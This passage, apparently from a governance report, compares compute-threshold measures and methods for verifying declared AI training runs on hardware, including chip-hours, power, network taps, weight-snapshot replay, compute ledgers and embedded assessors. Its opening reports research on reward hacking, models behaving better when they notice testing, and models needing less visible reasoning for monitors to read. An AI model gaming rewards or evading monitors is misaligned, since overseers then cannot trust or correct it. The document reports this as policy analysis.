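The third objection is that developers under a cap would probably train smaller raw models and compensate with more reinforcement learning, or even move ordinary next-token prediction into the reinforcement-learning stage. Kaplan thinks this could be more dangerous. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement-learning environments, and a mistake in how one of them awards points can teach a model to pursue the score by unwanted means. The company put four recent models through post-training at the same time and scored each for misaligned behaviour in an automated audit (lower is better). Haiku 5.5, the smallest, scored 3.19, Sonnet 5.5 3.10, Opus 5.5 2.79 and Fable 5.2 2.67.

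Kaplan calls this evidence preliminary. Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness of being tested, which may be why it behaved better. Comparing four models of different sizes cannot separate the effect of pretraining from everything else that varies with size. There is contrary evidence too from OpenAI, which found that models with lower loss can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning, leaving less for a monitor to read. Kaplan accepts the finding but expects monitoring models to improve along with the models they monitor.

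This third objection applies mainly to a cap. A developer that crosses a legal threshold must test and report but can continue training, so it has less reason to distort the way it builds models. The other two objections apply equally to a threshold and are enough to rule out loss as the only criterion.

Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add a score for the finished model (such as the index), direct tests of whether it can evade monitors, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Assessors with access similar to an employee's would check the company's unreleased models. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, objects to any limit on the capability of individual models, because companies would keep improving their methods while they waited. He would cap the compute a company can use or require a delay before deployment. Lorica (2026) notes in *The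 Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that Anthropic sees the same problem with a limit on pretraining.

### When each measure is available

A regulator that wants notice before training starts can calculate the number of operations from the planned parameters and tokens. A developer can also forecast loss and effective compute from smaller runs, but an outsider would have to trust its unpublished scaling curves. Nobody can measure the actual loss until the developer has a pretrained model to test. The index is available last because it requires a finished model and benchmark results.

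Even then, a score close to the threshold can be inconclusive. Epoch AI gives o3 a score of 146.8 with a 90% interval of 143.9 to 148.9, while Anthropic's version gives it 149. With a threshold of 148, o3 would be covered under Anthropic's version but not under Epoch AI's.

The table compares the measures, assuming that the raw count follows the European rules and that loss is measured on the model before post-training.

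| | Raw operation count | Effective compute | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known before training? | Yes, as an estimate | Only as a forecast from the developer's own data | Only as a forecast | No |
| Comparable across developers? | Yes, with one counting rule | Only with a shared baseline and test | Only on the same text, per character | Yes, with the same tests and settings |
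| Registers lower precision? | No | Yes, through the gain | Yes, through any loss of quality | Yes, through any loss of quality |
| Registers the benefit of sparsity? | No, only the operations saved | Yes, if measured at the right scale | Yes | Yes |
| Registers distillation? | Only the student's training and private synthetic data | Only if the gain includes it | During pretraining, but not afterwards | Yes |
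| Registers inference compute? | Not after release | Only if the test allows long answers | No | Yes, up to the budget tested |
| Resists manipulation? | Fairly well, if all runs are declared | Poorly, because the developer can choose a favourable baseline | Poorly, because raising the loss costs little | Partly, because weak test settings can lower the score |

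## Checking a declared training run on the hardware

Every law that counts training operations relies on the developer to report the total. Suppose a developer declares a run of 10^26 operations in BF16 on 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips at 40% utilisation. Each chip has a peak speed of 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP/s, so the cluster performs about 4.0 × 10^18 operations per second and needs 293 days. At the same utilisation, FP8 would cut this to 146 days. The regulator wants to confirm the total independently, preferably without seeing the model or its data. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) similarly says that checking a claim about an AI system should not compromise its security or expose proprietary information.

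### What chip-hours can settle

The declared run takes 70 million chip-hours. Cloud companies already log chip-hours, chip types, power and network use to bill their customers, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates these records as usable today. They are useful evidence because the developer doesn't write them. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) notes that some leading developers rely mainly on rented chips. But the records do not cover chips in a developer's own data centres, and each cloud company sees only what its own customers do.

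If the regulator knows the chip-hours but not the precision or the utilisation, the possible totals for this run are:

| Utilisation | All in BF16 | All in FP8 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5.0 × 10^25 | 1.0 × 10^26 |
| 40% | 1.0 × 10^26 | 2.0 × 10^26 |
| 60% | 1.5 × 10^26 | 3.0 × 10^26 |

The highest figure is six times the lowest. Even the lowest is five times the European threshold, so chip-hours alone would be enough to show that the run exceeds it. They would not be enough in California, because the threshold there, 10^26, falls inside the range.

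Chip-hours are most useful for showing that a small run stayed below a threshold. An H100 at its FP8 peak performs 7.1 × 10^18 operations in an hour, so 10^26 operations take at least 14 million chip-hours. A developer that used fewer on H100s cannot have reached the Californian threshold, whatever its precision or utilisation. For the European threshold, the minimum is 1.4 million chip-hours. DeepSeek-V3 used twice that many, so chip-hours alone could not clear it, even though its operation count was only a third of the threshold. Faster chips lower the minimum. A GB300 at its FP4 peak could perform 10^26 operations in 1.9 million chip-hours.

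### Evidence from a running cluster

An inspector who can observe the cluster has more to go on than a bill.

| Evidence | Number of operations | Precision | Training or inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip-hours | An upper limit, or a wide range | No | No |
| Power | A rough range, from the number of busy chips | No | Only with fine measurements |
| Network traffic | No | No | Often |
| On-chip activity counters | Yes, if the counters are trustworthy | Only if they count each format separately | Only indirectly |
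| Saved weights, with the training data | Yes, by repeating part of the run | Yes | Yes, because only training changes the weights |

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, equate 10,000 H100s with a facility of about 10 megawatts. At that rate the declared run uses 240,000 kilowatt-hours a day, 67 times the daily use of the training run for BLOOM, an open language model from 2022. Electricity meters could confirm that roughly the declared number of chips was busy for ten months. Their readings could not distinguish AI training from a climate simulation of the same size, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found no published estimate of how often power readings would raise a false alarm. Power readings also don't show which precision was used, since a chip can perform twice as many operations in FP8 as in BF16 without drawing twice the power.

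Finer electrical measurements can distinguish training from inference. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) used a coil around the supply cable to record 23.4 hours of the current flowing into a GPU. Software learned the current patterns of the chip when it was idle or answering questions and flagged anything else, so it needed no examples of forbidden training. It flagged at least 99.9% of the short stretches in which the chip was training, including those that Kimpson had disguised in five different ways. When training alternated with declared inference, the software detected all 188 episodes, with a median delay of three seconds.

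The monitor also raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. One alarm is too few to establish a reliable rate, but at that frequency, separate monitors on 10,000 chips would raise over 1,100 an hour. An inspector looking for a large training run could ignore isolated alarms, because such a run occupies thousands of chips at once. A bigger weakness is the reference recording of permitted work. An incomplete recording causes constant alarms, which are easy to notice, but one that includes work it shouldn't can make the monitor miss training without any sign of a fault. The inspector therefore has to supervise the recording. Kimpson's method identifies the kind of work a chip is doing but doesn't determine the number of operations.

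Training and running a chatbot produce different network traffic, because chips that train a model together must keep exchanging updates, while a chatbot only has to send out text. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training* puts the links between server racks at about 400 gigabytes per second. It reports that Google had the equivalent of about 3 million H100s in late 2025 and processed 480 trillion tokens a month. At 100 H100-equivalents per rack and four bytes per token, that token volume comes to about 25 kilobytes per second for each rack. The essay suggests fitting taps to the cables to confirm that traffic stays below 100 kilobytes per second, a limit that would leave room for text but make ordinary large-scale training impractical.

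Training methods that need less communication will weaken this signal. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, start-ups have pretrained models with up to 10 billion parameters across continents at ordinary internet speeds. A model of that size would have to be trained on 167 trillion tokens to reach the European threshold, so these methods do not yet affect enforcement of the existing laws.

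Cloud companies can combine such signals. Automatic classifiers identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model, in data from a cluster whose users were not trying to hide anything. Even at that accuracy, most flagged jobs would be false alarms if training runs were rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 jobs are training runs, and the classifier is right about 95% of the training runs and 95% of the other jobs. It would then flag 95 training runs and 495 other jobs, and a regulator would need a second check on every one.

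H100s also contain counters that record operations, instructions and memory use. These come closest to measuring compute as the laws define it, but Nvidia designed them for debugging, and they do not resist tampering. Even an untampered reading can differ from the legal total. To save memory, many developers repeat part of the forward pass during training, which can add up to 2N operations per token to the usual 6N, so the counters would show up to a third more than 6ND. Each chip in the declared run performs only 10^22 operations, and a chip answering users' questions would eventually reach the same count, so the regulator would have to link every chip's count to a particular job.

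### Shavit's scheme: repeating parts of the run

The best-known way to make that link comes from Shavit (2023), in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?*, written at Harvard. It checks the training process itself, using the model's weights as they change:

1. During training, software built into each chip occasionally saves a snapshot of the weights and computes a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any weight does. It stores the hash or sends it to a server that the inspector trusts.
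2. Inspectors choose chips at random and read their logs.
3. The developer supplies a transcript of the run that accounts for those hashes, with the training data and settings for each stage.
4. The verifier takes one snapshot, repeats the training steps that followed and compares the result with the next snapshot.

The random sample can be small if the run is large. Suppose a company has 100,000 chips and uses 10,000 of them for one run. An inspector who reads the logs of 44 random chips has a 99% chance of including at least one from that run, because 0.9^44 is about 0.01. For the same chance, the inspector would need to sample about 460 chips if the run used 1,000, and about 4,600 if it used 100.

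The verifier can also repeat just a sample of the run. If the transcript divides the run into 10,000 equal segments and 5% of them are false, checking 90 at random gives a 99% chance of finding a false one. For the declared run, 90 segments take 9 × 10^23 operations, or under three days on the same cluster. That is 0.9% of the run's computation, but more than Nvidia used to train its 12-billion-parameter test model.

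A regulator can learn most of what it needs from a successful check. The transcript contains the model's design and every training token, so the regulator can calculate 6ND directly. The check also establishes the precision, because repeating a BF16 segment in FP8 would round the numbers differently and produce different weights. For methods that round randomly, like Nvidia's 4-bit recipe, the transcript must also include the random choices.

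Even an honest repetition may not match exactly, because chips can add the same numbers in a different order and round them differently. The verifier therefore has to accept small deviations, and nobody has yet proved how large they can be before a false transcript could pass. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes current methods as heuristic, and Shavit left provably secure and efficient ones to future work. The check also covers only the training steps, not the operations that generated private synthetic data. The European total includes those operations, but they leave no trace in the student's weights.

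Whoever repeats a segment also has to see the weights and data. Shavit suggests using a neutral cluster that both the developer and the verifier trust. A zero-knowledge proof would avoid this disclosure, because it mathematically certifies that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Shavit considered such proofs too inefficient for large training runs, but *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) argues that they can work at that scale. If this is right, a developer could prove its operation count to a regulator in another country without revealing its weights or data.

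### Chips that vouch for their own work

Another approach is to have the chip sign a statement about what it ran. The H100 already contains the basic parts. Nvidia fuses a secret key into each chip during manufacture. When the chip starts, it checks that its built-in software carries Nvidia's signature. It then runs the work in a trusted execution environment, an area that even the machine's owner cannot see inside. The chip also produces a signed report, which a separate secure processor verifies. In principle, such a report could confirm that a training run stayed below a threshold, or that a safety test gave a particular result, without revealing the model.

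Secure environments on AI chips cannot yet check the declared run. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found in April 2026 that they did not support jobs spread over several chips, and this run uses 10,000. Cloud companies also adopted the technology to protect customers from one another, but a regulator needs protection against the chip's owner, who has physical access to the chip and plenty of time to tamper with it.

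Several designs would build the regulator's requirements into new chips. In one, a "guarantee processor" sits with the AI chip inside a tamper-proof enclosure, monitors every instruction and data transfer, and counts operations without counting any twice. The processor erases its secrets if somebody opens the enclosure. In another, thousands of tiny security blocks spread across the chip each hold an allowance that runs down with use. Ten thousand blocks of 40,000 transistors would take up 0.5% of an H100's 80 billion. Nobody has manufactured either design, tested either against physical attack, or measured how much the guarantee processor would slow the AI chip.

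*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) goes further and proposes that chips stop after a fixed number of operations. It acknowledges that mechanisms requiring hardware changes are not ready for use. A cap on each chip would also, like a counter, fail to distinguish training from ordinary service, because 10^22 operations on one chip can be a ten-thousandth of a frontier training run or months of ordinary service.

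### Dean and Larsen's compute ledger

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026), the most detailed proposal of late 2026, proposes that each AI company keep a ledger of everything its chips do and that an independent auditor check it. This would require no new chips. Dean and Larsen belong to the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that wants to slow AI development. Their main aim is to limit the share of compute that goes into making models more capable, but the ledger would also record the jobs that make up a training run.

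The company logs the chip-hours, chip type and time of every job. For research jobs it also logs the owner, code and datasets, and for inference it logs the model, the number of tokens and whether the output is later used in training. AI classifiers and human reviewers then sort the jobs by whether they improve capabilities, and the company estimates how much of its capacity was idle. About every two weeks, it publishes the shares of compute with an estimate of the error and descriptions of perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects that it classed as not improving capabilities. In the invented example, capability research falls from 66% of compute before the slowdown to 20% during it.

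To add up different chips, the company converts their hours into a common unit such as H100-equivalents:

total = hours on chip A × ratio for A + hours on chip B × ratio for B + ...

The result depends heavily on the ratio. Suppose a company used 10 million H100-hours and 4 million GB300-hours. Three ways of comparing the chips give very different totals:

| Basis of the ratio | H100s per GB300 | Total H100-equivalent hours |
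|---|---|---|
| BF16 speed | 2.5 | 20 million |
| Export-control score | 3.8 | 25 million |
| Fastest format on each chip | 7.6 | 40 million |

Less familiar chip designs are even harder to compare. *The case for more fine grained tracking of compute for AI* describes a chip from the Korean company FuriosaAI that builds its calculations from a larger basic step than a GPU does, so comparing their FLOP/s means comparing different units of work. Dean and Larsen propose that companies publish their conversion ratios. An outsider with the hours for each chip type could then recalculate the total on another basis. Checking a compute threshold would also require the ledger to record each job's number format and utilisation. An auditor could probably find the format in the logged code.

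Dean and Larsen think a company determined to mislead the auditor could defeat their basic version. They argue that additional measures could keep the error at around 6% even against such a company. That would be accurate enough to distinguish a company that uses 66% of its compute for capability research from one that uses 20%, but it is much less reassuring for a compute threshold. If the 6% refers to all of a company's compute, the error for a company with a million H100-equivalents would equal 60,000 chips running for a year. At 40% utilisation in BF16, those chips would perform 7.5 × 10^26 operations, enough for seven training runs at the Californian threshold.

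Larsen and Dean (2026), in a blog version of *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, say they published quickly and are "not very confident in any given detail". No company has yet run the ledger under audit, so the 6% is also better read as a target than as a measured result. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, gives the best argument for starting with the ledger anyway. Almost any restriction on AI research fails if a company can do the restricted work on unmonitored chips, so an inspector first needs an account of all the chips.

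The ledger would fill two gaps left by counting only the operations in the final run. It would include experiments, which no threshold counts and which Kaplan considers a major use of compute at Anthropic. It would also mark the inference that feeds into training, so an auditor could find the operations used to generate synthetic data, which the European rule includes but Shavit's scheme misses.

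### Which methods are ready

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* sorts twenty mechanisms by how close they are to use. The table shows those that are relevant to checking a declared training run.

| Readiness | Methods | What they depend on |
|---|---|---|
| Usable now | Cloud billing records, coarse power monitoring, classifiers on cooperative clusters, physical inspection | Equipment and records that already exist |
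| Near term | Chip registries, identity checks on cloud customers, location checks by software | Engineering and shared rules |
| Needs research | Tamper-resistant operation counters, signed reports for whole training runs, repeated training segments, guarantee processors | New chips, new protocols or both |

The usable methods suit a national regulator that can demand records and punish false ones. Rival states checking each other could not rely on records alone, and the methods that would suit them best are the least mature. Chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop on-chip mechanisms, and the new chips would take another four years to spread widely enough. If development started in 2026, they would be widespread enough between 2031 and 2034. The paper estimates that chip manufacturing will remain concentrated enough to impose such designs until sometime between 2032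 and 2036.

*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (2026) proposes avoiding this wait with a system that operators could add quickly to existing data centres. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) describes a possible component, a record of the data entering and leaving a cluster that an inspector could later compare with the declared work. The record is only raw evidence, so someone else must decide whether the declared work complied with the rules, and it does not cover undeclared chips.

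Location checks are the furthest along commercially. A trusted server sends the chip a coded challenge and times the reply, and because no signal travels faster than light, the delay limits how far away the chip can be. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports that Nvidia plans to require location verification from smaller cloud companies outside the United States but has given no start date. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology puts the accuracy at about 20 miles at best. The Chip Security Act, as introduced in Congress in May 2025, would make location checks compulsory for export-controlled AI chips. Such a law would help against smuggling, but a regulator checking a training total would learn only that the chips are where the developer says they are.

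### MIRI's lines and the clusters nobody declared

The agreement MIRI proposes is a much harder test than any existing law. It would ban training above 10^24 operations and post-training above 10^23, and would allow training between 10^22 and 10^24 only under oversight. The table shows how many H100s it would take to reach each threshold in about 290 days, in BF16 at 40% utilisation.

| Line (FLOP) | Source | H100s needed | Approximate power |
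|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 | California and New York | 10,000 | 10 megawatts |
| 10^25 | European Union | 1,000 | 1 megawatt |
| 10^24 | MIRI, ban on training | 100 | 100 kilowatts |
| 10^23 | MIRI, ban on post-training | 10 | 10 kilowatts |
| 10^22 | MIRI, start of oversight | 1 | 1 kilowatt |

Koopmanschap and Barten, of the Existential Risk Observatory, ask at what threshold each part of such an agreement would break down. They divide the task into monitoring the chips in declared facilities, keeping new chips from going to undeclared ones, and finding existing undeclared chips. Lower thresholds make the first task more expensive but not fundamentally harder, because inspectors monitor each chip individually and can switch the facility off if the results are inconclusive. New chips also remain traceable as long as only a handful of companies make all the essential parts and equipment.

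Finding existing hidden chips becomes intractable as compute thresholds fall. Satellites reliably detect data centres above about 10 megawatts, mainly by their cooling equipment, but may miss smaller ones. The declared run's cluster is at that limit. A cluster a hundredth of the size could reach the threshold for MIRI's ban on training in the same time as the declared run, and would need no more power than many ordinary commercial buildings.

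Documents and informants help only in part. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI located the data centres holding 15% of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips, although it looked only for large sites. It traced 15.7 million chips to the companies that own them. Another 1.1 million were in China, and the remaining 3.4 million belonged to smaller companies and unknown owners, so a hundred chips would be a tiny fraction of that last group.

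MIRI would let any unmonitored facility hold at most the equivalent of 16 H100s. At 40% utilisation in BF16, 16 H100s take five years to perform 10^24 operations, so the limit protects the ban on large training runs fairly well. It protects the ban on large post-training runs less well, because the same chips reach that ban's threshold of 10^23 operations in six months, or three months in FP8. They reach 10^22 in 18 days in BF16. Distillation needs even less compute. Fine-tuning each of the models distilled from R1 took fewer operations than any of MIRI's thresholds, and Muennighoff and colleagues used 16 H100s to train s1.

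A treaty could also forbid all training for a time and allow only inference from approved models. Inspectors could then recompute a sample of the declared answers and look for activity that the declarations do not explain, as Lui (2026) describes in *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification*. Verifying that training stays below a set number of operations is technically harder, but would let some training continue. Lui warns against relying entirely on the simpler option. The working paper on low-trust verification says that, between rival states, checking only the total number of training operations, or only the split between training and inference, would probably not be enough, and that inspectors would also have to examine what the declared jobs do.

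### What an outsider can check without the model

The measures proposed as replacements for the operation count differ in how much hardware evidence can contribute.

| Measure | What hardware evidence can establish | What else the checker needs |
|---|---|---|
| Operation count | A range, or the total if the verifier can repeat segments | Precision and utilisation, or the transcript |
| Bit-weighted count | A narrower range on some chips | Utilisation |
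| Effective compute | Only the actual operations | The developer's experiments with older methods |
| Pretraining loss | Which saved model came from the declared run | That model and fresh text |
| Capability index | Nothing | The finished model, with the settings customers get |
| Revenue and research spending | A rough check on the cost of compute | Audited accounts |

A bit-weighted count narrows the range for the declared run from a factor of six to a factor of three, because the number format no longer affects the count on an H100.

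To measure loss, a tester would still have to run the model, but it could use Shavit's snapshots to confirm that the developer had handed over the right one. It would compare the hash of the model it received with the last hash logged in pretraining. The capability index is the only measure a regulator could use without checking the hardware at all, and it could do much of the testing of released models as an ordinary customer.

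Access to unreleased models and internal records depends mostly on the companies. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's. It compared the six to bank examiners whom regulators station on site. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, although OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

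An assessor who can see a company's job logs could supply the precision and utilisation of the declared run, and so reduce the sixfold range to a few per cent. These assessors may do that only if the scope each has agreed allows it, and the two arrangements cover only companies that volunteered.
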